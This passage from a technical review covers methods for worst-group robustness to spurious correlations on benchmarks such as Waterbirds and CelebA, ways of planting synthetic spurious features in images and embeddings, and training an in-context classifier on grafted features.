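Group labels enter JTT when the researchers choose its settings, such as how long the first network trains and how often to repeat its errors. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. They then chose again by average accuracy, which is all that somebody without group labels could do. They did the same for LfF and for CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over whichever fraction of the images currently has the highest loss. Worst-group test accuracy was:

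| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

An ERM network that Liu and colleagues tuned with group labels reached 72.6% and 47.2%, and all three methods score lower than this when tuned without group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, and both make it easier for a network to memorize the exceptions.

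### Labelling a few images and predicting the rest

If validation images have to be labeled anyway to choose settings, their labels can also be used for training. Nam and colleagues use half of them to train a second network that predicts the spurious feature, and the other half to check it. This network then predicts the missing labels on the training images, and Group DRO runs on the predicted groups.

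In this kind of training, the predictor learns from its own confident guesses on unlabelled images. It becomes confident about common groups first, so those groups soon dominate the training images. Nam and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each group so that every group contributes about the same number of images. In one CelebA run, a fixed threshold admitted more than 105,000 images, of which 0.7% were predicted to show blond men. With separate thresholds, the predictor learned from about 2,400 images, and blond men made up 29.5% of them.

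Nam and colleagues compared their method, SSA, with JTT on ever smaller parts of the validation set. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Validation labels used | JTT, Waterbirds | SSA, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | SSA, CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

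In the SSA experiments, Group DRO with every training label reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. SSA nearly matched Group DRO on Waterbirds with a fortieth as many labels, using 119 images, a tenth of the validation set. Only 58 of those images were used to train the predictor, 6 of which belonged to the worst group.

The Waterbirds figure makes the method look better than it should, because it depends on the composited validation set. Waterbirds on land, the worst group, make up six of the 58 labeled images, or about 10%, but only 1.2% of the training data. A random sample of 58 training images would contain 0.7 of them on average, and about half of such samples would contain none. CelebA is the better test, since blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set. There, 5% of the validation labels covers 993 images, of which 8 show blond men, and only 4 of those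 8 were used to train the predictor. SSA still reached 86.7%, although the predictor recognized the sex of only 75.7% of blond men.

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why such rough predictions can be good enough. It also trains on groups predicted from a partly labelled dataset, and it bounds the resulting loss on the worst group. Suppose the predictor draws each image's group at random, according to the probabilities it has estimated. With high probability, the worst-group loss then exceeds the best achievable one by no more than a term of the order

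$$\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. Here $r$ limits the error in the estimated probabilities, $q$ is the share of the smallest group and $n$ is the number of images. The predictor does not have to tell the groups apart perfectly, as long as its probabilities are accurate. But a small group magnifies any error. On Waterbirds $q$ is about 0.012, so an $r$ of just 1% makes the first term about 0.86. In the worst case, nearly all the mistakes would fall on the waterbirds on land, and most of that group would carry the wrong label.

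### Example images from elsewhere

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, label no images from the dataset at all. For Waterbirds, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, with no birds in the prompts. Their method, Concept DRO, then works as follows:

1. Train a network on Waterbirds with ERM.
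2. Run the 100 generated pictures through it and fit a linear classifier that separates land from water in the embeddings.
3. Score each training and validation image by how closely its embedding points in the direction of "land".
4. Split the scores into two clusters and treat these as the spurious-feature labels.
5. Run Group DRO with the inferred groups, and use the inferred groups to choose the settings too.

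Worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, about one percentage point below Group DRO with true labels in the same comparison (89.9% and 88.9%). Using 40 pictures worked nearly as well as using 100. The method also tunes on inferred groups, so it avoids the dependence on validation labels that undermines JTT.

The method depends heavily on knowing what the spurious feature looks like. The prompts named bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes, the same scenes that Sagawa and colleagues used to build the Waterbirds dataset. With prompts for the habitat of a landbird or waterbird, worst-group accuracy was 80.1%. With prompts that mentioned only a land or water background, it was 53.1%, which is worse than the 62.6% of ERM. On CelebA, the prompts could be less specific. Prompts for generic pictures of men and women, without the word "celebrity", still gave 75.6%,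 compared with 47.7% for ERM.

Given these results, the alternative to a synthetic substitute on Waterbirds is around a hundred labels or a few lines of prompts, for someone who already knows that the background is the problem and can describe it. Group labels for the full training set matter mainly as an upper limit on performance. A synthetic method would save the most where nobody has yet identified the spurious feature.

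### Borrowing the feature from a related task

Bao and colleagues' method, TOFU, uses another classification task to learn about the spurious feature. If grass misleads a classifier of cows and camels, it may also mislead a classifier of sheep and antelopes. The source task needs data from at least two environments in which the correlation between the spurious feature and the label differs in strength. The target task needs only images and class labels.

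A classifier trained in one source environment will make mistakes in the other, and these mistakes reveal the spurious feature. If the classifier associates camels with desert, the camels it gets right in the second environment will mostly stand in desert and the ones it gets wrong will mostly stand on grass. Bao and colleagues prove more generally that, among images of the same class, those with the same outcome have more similar spurious features than those with different outcomes. They train an embedding that places images with the same class and outcome close together, so that it encodes the background. Then they cluster the target images of each class in this embedding and run Group DRO on the clusters.

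Transferring the source classifier itself works much less well than TOFU. On coloured digits, Bao and colleagues trained a colour-blind classifier to tell 0 from 1 and reused its features to tell 2 from 3. On test images where the correlation with colour was reversed, accuracy was below the 50% that a constant answer would get, both with and without fine-tuning. The source classifier's answers did not depend on colour, but its internal features still encoded it. TOFU's accuracy was over 70%, close to that of a model with direct access to the colours.

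Over 12 such transfers with artificial environments, TOFU beat the best alternative by 22.9 points and came within 0.3 points of a model that had the true spurious feature. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy over 38 unlabelled attributes was 18 points above the best alternative. TOFU still requires that somebody has recorded the environments in the source task, and that the two tasks share the same bias. Reusing the classifier's features is the most obvious way to carry robustness from one problem to another, and it failed here, so robustness learned from synthetic features may not transfer either.

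### Methods that claim to need no group labels

A few methods use no group labels, outside examples or related tasks in training or tuning, although researchers still need a labelled test set to check the results. One of these, GEORGE, clusters the embeddings of an ERM network within each class and runs Group DRO on the clusters. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it reached 76.2% on Waterbirds and 54.9% on CelebA. It does well when the groups form distinct clusters, as with coloured digits, but faces form less distinct ones.

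Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that most supposedly label-free methods still need group information for tuning and assume that every group occurs in the training data.

There is strong evidence that group labels matter for tuning. JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO collapse when tuned for average accuracy, while plain ERM can do well when tuned with group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues quote an ERM network from Bardenhagen and colleagues that reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA when its developers used group labels only for validation. That equals JTT's score on Waterbirds and comes within 4 points of it on CelebA, with no change to the training method. Tsirigotis and colleagues compare this with an ERM network that scored 72.6% and 47.2%, which their table lists as using no group labels. Those figures are identical to the ones from Liu and colleagues, who did tune ERM on the worst group,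 so Tsirigotis and colleagues seem to have missed this use of group labels.

Their own method, uLA, replaces the spurious-feature label with the prediction of a deliberately weak classifier. They pretrain a network on the images without labels, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on its embeddings to predict the class. A second network $h$ then starts from the same pretrained weights and trains with an adjusted output:

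$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{y}_{\text{weak}}(x))\big),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated frequency of class $y$ given the weak classifier's answer and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that 95% of the images the weak classifier calls waterbirds really are waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment gives "waterbird" a head start of $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ on all of these images. The second network has little left to learn from the typical ones, but it has to overcome that head start on the exceptions. At test time, the adjustment is dropped and only $h$ decides.

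The weak classifier also replaces group labels in tuning. Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation images into cells by true class and weak prediction, then choose the settings with the highest average accuracy across cells or the highest accuracy on the worst cell. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions as the spurious feature, this criterion correlated at 0.82 with accuracy averaged equally over the true groups. The correlation was 0.69 when they trained the weak classifier end to end with class labels. Such a network can fit the whole training set, in which case its errors no longer identify the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

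Without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Logit correction, the best method in the comparison that tuned with group labels, reached 90.5% and 88.1%. Accuracy without the labels was therefore about 4 points lower on Waterbirds and 2 points lower on CelebA, although the CelebA result varied by 3.7 points between runs. MaskTune, another method without group labels, reached 86.4% and 78.0%.

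uLA works only if the weak classifier's mistakes follow the spurious feature. That is plausible on these benchmarks, but the theorem of Lin and colleagues rules out any guarantee. If the core feature were easier to read than the spurious one, the adjustment would push the network away from the core feature. Group labels may also have shaped the method indirectly. Tsirigotis and colleagues recommend tuning on the worst cell when there are few classes and on the average otherwise. Discovering such a rule requires benchmarks with known groups.

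To test the assumption that every group occurs in training, they used photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task is to recognize the shape, and colour is the spurious feature. Each shape appeared in training in only some of the six colours, but in all six in testing. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over all combinations of shape and colour:

| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
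| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

With two of six colours, a third of the combinations occur in training, and ERM gets about a third of the test images right, as expected of a network that recognizes the combinations it has seen and fails on nearly all the others. Group DRO does no better even with the true labels, because it cannot give more weight to a group that has no images. Logit correction with five colours is the only clear exception among the older methods.

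We can learn little about group labels from uLA's large lead in this table, though. In a separate experiment, Tsirigotis and colleagues replaced the weak classifier's predictions with the true colours, and accuracy rose considerably. They conclude that the predictions do not recover the colour well when combinations are missing, and attribute uLA's gain over the other methods to pretraining on unlabelled images.

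## How to insert a synthetic spurious feature

Researchers who plant a spurious feature themselves don't need annotators, clusters or a weak classifier to find out which images have it, because the program that inserts it can save its value. With two classes and a feature that has two values, the program repeats four steps:

1. Take an image $x$ with class $y$.
2. Set $s = y$ with probability $\rho$, and $s = 1 - y$ otherwise.
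3. Insert the feature: $x' = T(x, s)$, where $T$ is the chosen operation.
4. Save $x'$, $y$ and $s$, which also give the group $g = 2y + s$.

The probability $\rho$ sets the strength of the correlation, and $\rho = 0.95$ matches Waterbirds. Generating each spurious-feature label takes only one random number. Harutyunyan and colleagues make use of this because their training method needs these labels, which they point out are "readily available" with synthetic data. Step 2 still requires the class labels $y$.

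The steps leave the operation $T$ open. Researchers have drawn on the pixels, composited or generated whole images, and edited embeddings.

### Drawing on the pixels

Most pixel edits fit one formula. Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 where the program draws something and 0 elsewhere, and let $p_s$ be the pattern for value $s$. Then

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p_s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Mask values between 0 and 1 give a translucent watermark.

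The simplest pattern is a square, which Tao and Shokri (2025) add in three ways in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. In their drawings of foxes and cats, a fox gets a square in the top left corner and a cat gets one in the top right, so position alone encodes $s$. For triangles that point up or down, the square sits at a random height in the leftmost or rightmost column. In photographs of two blue bird species, the square's colour encodes $s$: green for indigo buntings and red for blue grosbeaks. The square can appear anywhere except on the beak, because beak size is the only visible difference between the species.

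Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around CIFAR-10 images, with a different colour for each of the ten classes. An image gets its class's colour with probability $\rho$ and otherwise one of the other nine at random. The border is 4 pixels wide and the images are 32 by 32 pixels, so if the border replaces the pixels beneath it, it covers $1 - (24/32)^2$, or 44%, of the image.

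Noise spreads over the whole image and needs no mask. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, imitate the traces of different scanners this way. For each pixel, they draw a value $n$ uniformly between 0 and 0.15. If the program simply adds it, the operation is

$$x' = x + s\,n.$$

The noise is faint enough that the paper's illustration shows it amplified. Because the noise averages 0.075 rather than 0, it also makes the marked images slightly brighter, and a network could learn to detect the brightness and ignore the grain. Subtracting 0.075 from the noise would remove this brightness difference.

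### A worked example: symbols on chest X-rays

Hospitals often leave marks on their X-rays, and a network can learn to rely on these marks instead of the lungs. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, used watermarks to reproduce this problem. They trained networks to detect five findings, such as edema (fluid in the lungs), and assigned each finding its own watermark symbol.

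During training, the program selects an X-ray for marking with probability 0.9. A selected X-ray gets correct marks with probability 0.9, meaning the symbols of all findings that are present. Otherwise it gets the symbols of all findings that are absent. For a patient whose only finding is edema, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Share of X-rays | Symbols on this X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct marks | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | Edema |
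| Misleading marks | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | The other four |
| No marks | 10% | None |

The edema symbol therefore appears on 81% of X-rays with edema and 9% of those without. Training on the 10% of X-rays with no symbol encourages the network to learn some features of the lungs as well.

If a patient has none of the five findings, correct marking adds no symbols, so only the saved record shows whether the X-ray was marked correctly or left unmarked. Misleading marking would add all five symbols to the same X-ray. Presumably few patients have all five findings, so a network could learn that many symbols together mean the marks are wrong. Deciding separately for each symbol whether it should mislead would weaken that clue.

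### Compositing and generating images

Compositing keeps the object and replaces everything around it. If $M$ now covers the object, and $b_s$ is a randomly chosen background of type $s$, then

$$x' = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot b_s.$$

Waterbirds is the standard example. Labeling again takes no extra work, but outlining the objects may. The bird photographs came with masks, but in a collection without them, a person or a segmentation program has to trace each object first.

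In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) reverse the roles of object and background in their SpuCoSun dataset. The class is the type of scene: recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. The spurious feature is an object generated by a text-to-image model, such as a golf ball in a recreational scene or a watermelon in a residential one. In each class, 98.5% of the training images contain the usual kind of object, and each of the three other kinds appears in 0.5%.

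A text-to-image model can also produce the entire picture. *Spawrious* is a benchmark of about 152,000 photorealistic images made this way, in which classes correlate with backgrounds. It has easy, medium and hard versions of two arrangements: one-to-one, where each class goes with one background, and many-to-many, where groups of classes go with groups of backgrounds. *Spawrious* uses a captioning model, which describes images in words, to discard unsuitable pictures. Some check of this sort is necessary because the image model may leave out something the prompt specifies, a problem that does not arise when a program draws a square.

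### Adding a vector to the embedding

If a pretrained network has already turned the images into embeddings, editing those is cheaper than editing pixels, because nobody has to run the network again. Write $z$ for an embedding and $v$ for a fixed vector of the same length. The operation is

$$z' = z + (2s - 1)\,v,$$

which adds $v$ when $s = 1$ and subtracts it when $s = 0$.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used this operation to make Waterbirds-severe, with the background as $s$ and $v$ scaled to the average norm (length) of the image embeddings. The program needs each image's background label before it can add the vector, so this dataset doesn't save any labeling. To insert a new feature instead, the program would draw $s$ at random, as in step 2.

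A vector of this size is very easy to detect. The operation shifts the two sets of embeddings in opposite directions along $v$, each by one average norm. If the embeddings vary about equally in all 768 dimensions, their spread along any direction is only about $1/\sqrt{768}$ of the norm, or 3.6%. The midpoint between the two sets is then about 28 standard deviations from the centre of either. Even with a vector a tenth as long, it would be 2.8 standard deviations away, and a linear classifier would identify the feature correctly more than 99% of the time. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so these figures are rough.

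The vector also leaves the core feature intact, because a linear classifier can ignore $v$ by using weights at right angles to it. This gives up just one of the 768 dimensions. The length of $v$ therefore controls difficulty without changing the information about the bird. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied this length from zero, which gives ordinary Waterbirds, to the full norm used in Waterbirds-severe.

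### Grafting

An arbitrary vector may not resemble anything that a real photograph would produce. Grafting avoids this by taking its values from other images. To separate cats from dogs, for example, the program picks a random set $K$ of embedding dimensions and a few of the cats. For each of these cats $i$, it picks a random dog $j$ and sets

$$z'_{i,d} = \begin{cases} z_{j,d} & \text{if } d \in K, \\ z_{i,d} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

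It then does the same to a few dogs, using values from cats.

This made-up example has four images and four dimensions. High values are typical of cats and low values of dogs. The program selects dimensions 2 and 4 and swaps their values between Cat B and Dog A. The class $y$ is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and $s$ records whether the values in dimensions 2 and 4 came from a cat or a dog.

| Image | Before | After | $y$ | $s$ | $g$ |
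| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat A | 9, 8, 7, 9 | 9, 8, 7, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat B | 8, 9, 9, 7 | 8, 2, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog A | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 9, 3, 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog B | 2, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Before the exchange, every dimension separates the cats from the dogs. Afterwards, dimensions 1 and 3 still do, but a classifier that uses only dimensions 2 and 4 gets Cat B and Dog A wrong. Grafting creates a spurious feature by making the exchanged dimensions less reliable predictors of the label. Those dimensions may well encode something real about the animal, such as its fur. They count as spurious only because each grafted embedding takes its label from the dimensions that were not exchanged.

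Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the operation in their text as overwriting, which matches the formula, but illustrate it as a swap, which matches the table. A swap keeps the same set of values in each dimension and changes only which image has each value. Overwriting can leave the donor image unchanged, so the copied values appear in two images.

In their experiments, they applied grafting to iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 5,089 kinds of plants and animals. They kept the 239 categories with at least 500 images and reserved 48 of them for testing. The other 191 give 18,145 possible pairs of classes. For each training set, the program does the following:

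1. Pick two of the 191 categories and draw 200 images from each.
2. Pick a number $k$ between 0 and 199, each equally likely.
3. Pick $k$ of the 768 embedding dimensions at random.
4. Graft those dimensions in 10% of each class, or 20 images.
5. Draw further images of both classes as questions, and graft 50% of each class.

Grafting affects about 100 dimensions on average, or 13% of the embedding, and never more than 26%. When $k$ is 0, which happens in one set out of 200, the set has no spurious feature. The questions in step 5 are split equally among the four groups, so relying on the grafted dimensions doesn't help answer them. Harutyunyan and colleagues used these sets to train an in-context learner, a network that reads labelled examples as input and classifies a new one without changing its weights.

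### Choosing strength, form and position

A strong correlation makes ERM fail clearly, but it also leaves few exceptions to learn from. With 200 images per class, $\rho = 0.95$ would leave only 10 minority images in each, half as many as grafting provides. Truong and Truong measured the effect of $\rho$ by training a small network on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders and testing it on images without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% at $\rho = 0.5$, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1, which is about chance for ten classes. Raising $\rho$ from 0.95 to 1 lowered accuracy by 48 points, more than twice the drop between 0.5 and 0.95. A perfect correlation is useful mainly as a control, or for testing methods that get extra information about the core feature.

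These values of $\rho$ don't carry over to tasks with two classes. With ten colours, a border colour that is right half the time is still a strong clue and becomes uninformative only at $\rho = 0.1$, whereas with two classes a feature is uninformative at 0.5. It is also hard to say which value is realistic. Palepu and Beam concede that their correlation was probably stronger than those in typical datasets, and they chose it partly because it made the network's reliance on the marks easier to see.

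Boland and colleagues compared noise with small squares, which stand in for hospital tags and treatment devices. The table shows their results for networks trained with ERM to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Each number is the gap between the share of collapsed lungs the network detected in X-rays that fit the training correlation and the share it detected in X-rays that break it. A gap of 0 is ideal, and 1 means the network depends entirely on the inserted feature. The columns show how closely the feature followed the label in training.

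| Inserted feature | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.445 | 0.745 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.387 | 0.735 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Square in a random place | 0.201 | 0.423 | 0.791 | 0.991 |

The square misleads the network less when its position varies, at least if the correlation is imperfect. The pattern was less regular on photographs of skin lesions, where the fixed square produced a larger gap than the noise at 85% correlation (0.376 compared with 0.274).

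Noise and squares also affect different parts of a network. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of networks trained with a perfect correlation. These classifiers became overconfident in the earliest layers when the feature was noise, but mostly in the later layers when it was a square. A method that learns to resist only squares may therefore get little training on features that a network picks up in its early layers. However, squares are easy to keep away from the part of the image that matters, which is impossible with noise over every pixel.

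A fixed position is realistic for hospital tags, but it can interact with data augmentation, the random flips and crops that many training programs apply to images. A left-right flip would turn the fox's square in Tao and Shokri's drawings into the cat's. Boland and colleagues tested flips and small rotations as a remedy. With a perfect correlation, these reduced the gap for the fixed square from 0.777 to 0.161 on skin lesions, but only from 1.000 to 0.979 on chest X-rays. To plant a feature that survives training, it is safer to insert it after augmentation.

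Networks learn a spurious feature more easily when it varies less. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun that differ only in their objects. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the "fast" version, but can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the "slow" version. The other objects differ in the same way. Networks learned the uniform objects sooner, and worst-group accuracy for ERM was 21.9% in the fast version and 29.3% in the slow one.

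Easy features hurt ERM more, but they also make minority images easier for some methods to identify. JTT, which treats an early network's errors as the likely minority images, reached 63.5% in the fast version and 55.8% in the slow one. Anyone who inserts the feature already has a record of the groups and doesn't need to infer them. Slow features are therefore more practical for training than they would be with unlabelled data. They probably also resemble natural features more closely, since lakes and faces vary at least as much as balls do.

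The last choice is how the new feature relates to those already in the image. If the program uses only the class and a random number to choose $s$, then

$$P(s \mid x, y) = P(s \mid y).$$

Within each class, the planted feature is then independent of the background, the lighting and everything else in the original image. This makes the results easier to interpret. If a network fails on images with the wrong square, the cause can't be that those images also tend to have unusual backgrounds. Small samples can still be unbalanced by chance. If half the cats in a collection are indoors, a random sample of 20 will contain 10 indoor cats on average, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising.

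As Harutyunyan and colleagues used them, neither embedding operation is fully independent in this sense. In Waterbirds-severe, the vector follows the background exactly. In grafting, the values copied from a dog may also encode the dog's usual surroundings. This dependence makes an experiment less clean, but it may help training, because natural spurious features are also entangled with the rest of the image.

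These choices can vary within a dataset. Boland and colleagues also planted two features at once, each tied to a different class. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one type of spurious feature on iNaturalist and that this probably had a large effect on what their network learned. They suggest using several features at once, unequal class sizes, and different strengths of correlation.

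### Checks before training

Three quick tests can show whether the planted feature is likely to be useful. The first is whether a linear probe can detect it. Ordinary Waterbirds did poorly on this test with DINOv2 embeddings, which is why Harutyunyan and colleagues added the vector. The test set needs equal numbers of images in each group, because if the feature matches the class in 90% of the test images, a probe that reads only the class will score 90% without detecting the feature.

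Next, an ERM network should do badly on the minority groups, since otherwise a robustness method has little to fix. To check this, Palepu and Beam built two extra test sets. In one, every X-ray with a given finding has that finding's symbol, and in the other, every X-ray without the finding has it. They report the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

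| Training images | Test: no symbols | Test: helpful symbols | Test: misleading symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The network trained on marked X-rays followed the symbols almost perfectly, even when they were wrong. Yet it did as well as the other network on X-rays without symbols, so it had learned to read the lungs but stopped doing so whenever a symbol was present.

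The top row of this table also shows that the core feature is still visible. Symbols made practically no difference to a network that had never trained on them, so they can't be hiding much of the lungs. A similar check for grafted embeddings would be to train a probe to predict the class from the dimensions that grafting didn't change, of which there are always at least 569.

The noise that Boland and colleagues added to skin lesions does worse on this test. Their network trained on clean images should have had no reason to treat noisy images differently, but its detection gap was 0.409 with noise, compared with about 0.05 with squares. They suspect that the noise destroys useful texture. An ERM network trained with noise that followed the label 75% of the time had a smaller gap, 0.253, probably because it had become used to noisy images. At that setting, a large gap is not evidence that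 a network has learned the correlation, and fainter noise would make a better test.

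## Training an in-context classifier on synthetic features

Harutyunyan and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) wanted to train an in-context learner that takes a few hundred labelled examples of a new task, infers from them which feature is spurious, and classifies further images without relying on it. If a network could learn to do this with synthetic features and then do it with natural ones, nobody would have to label the natural ones. Training Group DRO on images with a planted square would be less general, since at best it would give a classifier that resists squares on one task.

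The network is a transformer, the kind used in large language models. Its input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, an operation called attention.

The standard way to train such an in-context learner is on sequences that alternate between images and their labels and end with an unlabelled image:

$$(x_1, \tilde{y}_1, \dots, x_n, \tilde{y}_n, x_{n+1}).$$

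Here $x_i$ is the embedding of an image and $\tilde{y}_i$ is a vector that stands for its label. The labelled examples are the context, and the last image is the query. The network learns to predict the class of each image from everything before it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues call this the naive approach, and when they tried it on Waterbirds, it failed in two ways that the full recipe has to prevent. First, every sequence posed the same task, so the network could store the difference between landbirds and waterbirds in its weights and ignore the examples. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.0% with 4 examples in the context to 84.8% with 512. Second, the queries came from the same skewed data as the examples, so training rewarded the network for using the background.

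### Building a training sequence

The recipe turns each grafted iNaturalist set of frozen DINOv2 embeddings into one sequence. The 400 labelled images, 10% of them grafted, form the context, and further images, 50% of them grafted, are the queries. The 48 test categories are all the amphibians and mammals plus a random 10% of the categories, so some test tasks involve whole animal groups that are missing from the training tasks.

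Each sequence has 200 context images and 200 queries from each category. The researchers set aside half of each training category for validation, so a category with 500 photographs has 250 left for training, and only 50 of those remain after 200 are used as context. The program therefore draws queries with replacement, and the same image can appear several times.

The two percentages matter more than anything else in the recipe. In the context, the grafted dimensions point to the right class 90% of the time. In the queries they do so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Suppose a network relied on those dimensions alone and gave 90% probability to the class they suggest, as the context seems to justify. If the queries followed the same correlation as the context, its average loss would be

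$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

With balanced queries it is

$$-0.5 \ln 0.9 - 0.5 \ln 0.1 \approx 1.20,$$

which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering "50%". Training therefore penalizes the network for trusting the spurious feature, however well that feature fits the examples.

### A query after every example

Ending each sequence with a single balanced query would be simpler, but the naive approach also trains the network to classify the context images, where the spurious feature still helps. When Harutyunyan and colleagues balanced only the last query, the network did much better at the full context length but was about as unreliable as before at shorter lengths. Giving the final prediction more weight in the loss did not work either in their preliminary experiments.

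They put a balanced query after every labelled example and stopped asking the network to classify the context images:

$$S = (x_1, \tilde{y}_1, q_1, x_2, \tilde{y}_2, q_2, \dots, x_n, \tilde{y}_n, q_n).$$

Query $q_i$ tests what the network can do with the first $i$ examples, so earlier queries must not influence it. This requires two changes to the transformer.

The first is to the attention mask, a table that determines which tokens can draw on which. Number the tokens from 1 to $3n$, so that the queries are tokens 3, 6, 9 and so on. Token $i$ can use token $j$ if $M_{i,j} = 1$, where

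$$M_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i < j, \\ 0 & \text{if } i > j \text{ and } j \text{ is a multiple of } 3, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is standard and stops a token from using later tokens. The second line hides each query from all later tokens. A query can still use itself, since otherwise the network would have nothing to classify.

The other change is to the position indices, which tell the transformer where each token stands in the sequence. Ordinary numbering would count the queries and push the later examples further along. Harutyunyan and colleagues give token $i$ the index

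$$2 \left\lfloor \frac{i-1}{3} \right\rfloor + \big((i-1) \bmod 3\big),$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. Each query then has the same index as the context image that follows it.

Here is a made-up sequence with three examples, for the task of telling robins (class 0) from finches (class 1):

| Token | Content | Position index | Tokens it can use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $x_1$, a robin | 0 | 1 |
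| 2 | $\tilde{y}_1$, label 0 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | $q_1$, a finch | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | $x_2$, a finch | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | $\tilde{y}_2$, label 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 6 | $q_2$, a robin | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 7 | $x_3$, a robin | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| 8 | $\tilde{y}_3$, label 0 | 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| 9 | $q_3$, a finch | 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 |

Tokens 3 and 6 each appear only in their own row. For the last query, the input is therefore equivalent to three labelled birds followed by one unlabelled bird, indexed 0 to 6 without gaps. Anyone who later uses the network supplies this kind of input, with one query at the end.

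The loss averages over all the queries. Let $c_i$ be the class of $q_i$ and let $f_\theta(S_i)$ be the probability of class 1 that the network gives after the first $3i$ tokens. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ -c_i \ln f_\theta(S_i) - (1 - c_i) \ln\big(1 - f_\theta(S_i)\big) \Big].$$

If the network in the example gave the three queries probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 for "finch", the losses would be 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11, with an average of about 0.39.

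The layout also saves a lot of computation. With 400 examples, one sequence has 1,200 tokens and yields 400 predictions. Running a separate sequence for each context length would take 160,800 tokens to make the same predictions, or 134 times as many.

Early queries can be harder than later ones. Half of all queries are grafted, but if the context is in random order, there is about a one in three chance that the first ten examples contain no grafted image. Nothing in the context then distinguishes the spurious dimensions from the rest, so the network cannot detect a spurious feature. The best it can do is spread its reliance over many dimensions.

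### Permuting the embedding dimensions

To stop the network from memorizing, the program shuffles the embedding dimensions anew for each sequence. With four dimensions and the order (3, 1, 4, 2), the embedding 9, 8, 7, 1 becomes 7, 9, 1, 8. Every image in the sequence, including the queries, gets the same shuffle, so the distances between images don't change and a robin is still close to other robins. But a rule like "robins have a high value in dimension 12" is useless in the next sequence, so the network has to infer from that sequence's examples how to recognize a robin.

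Harutyunyan and colleagues first considered rotating the embeddings, which also preserves distances. Generating a random rotation for each sequence was too slow, so they stored 10,000 rotations. Combined with the 4,795 Waterbirds images, these gave only about 48 million different inputs, which the network could still partly memorize. Permutations are quick to generate, and their number is practically unlimited.

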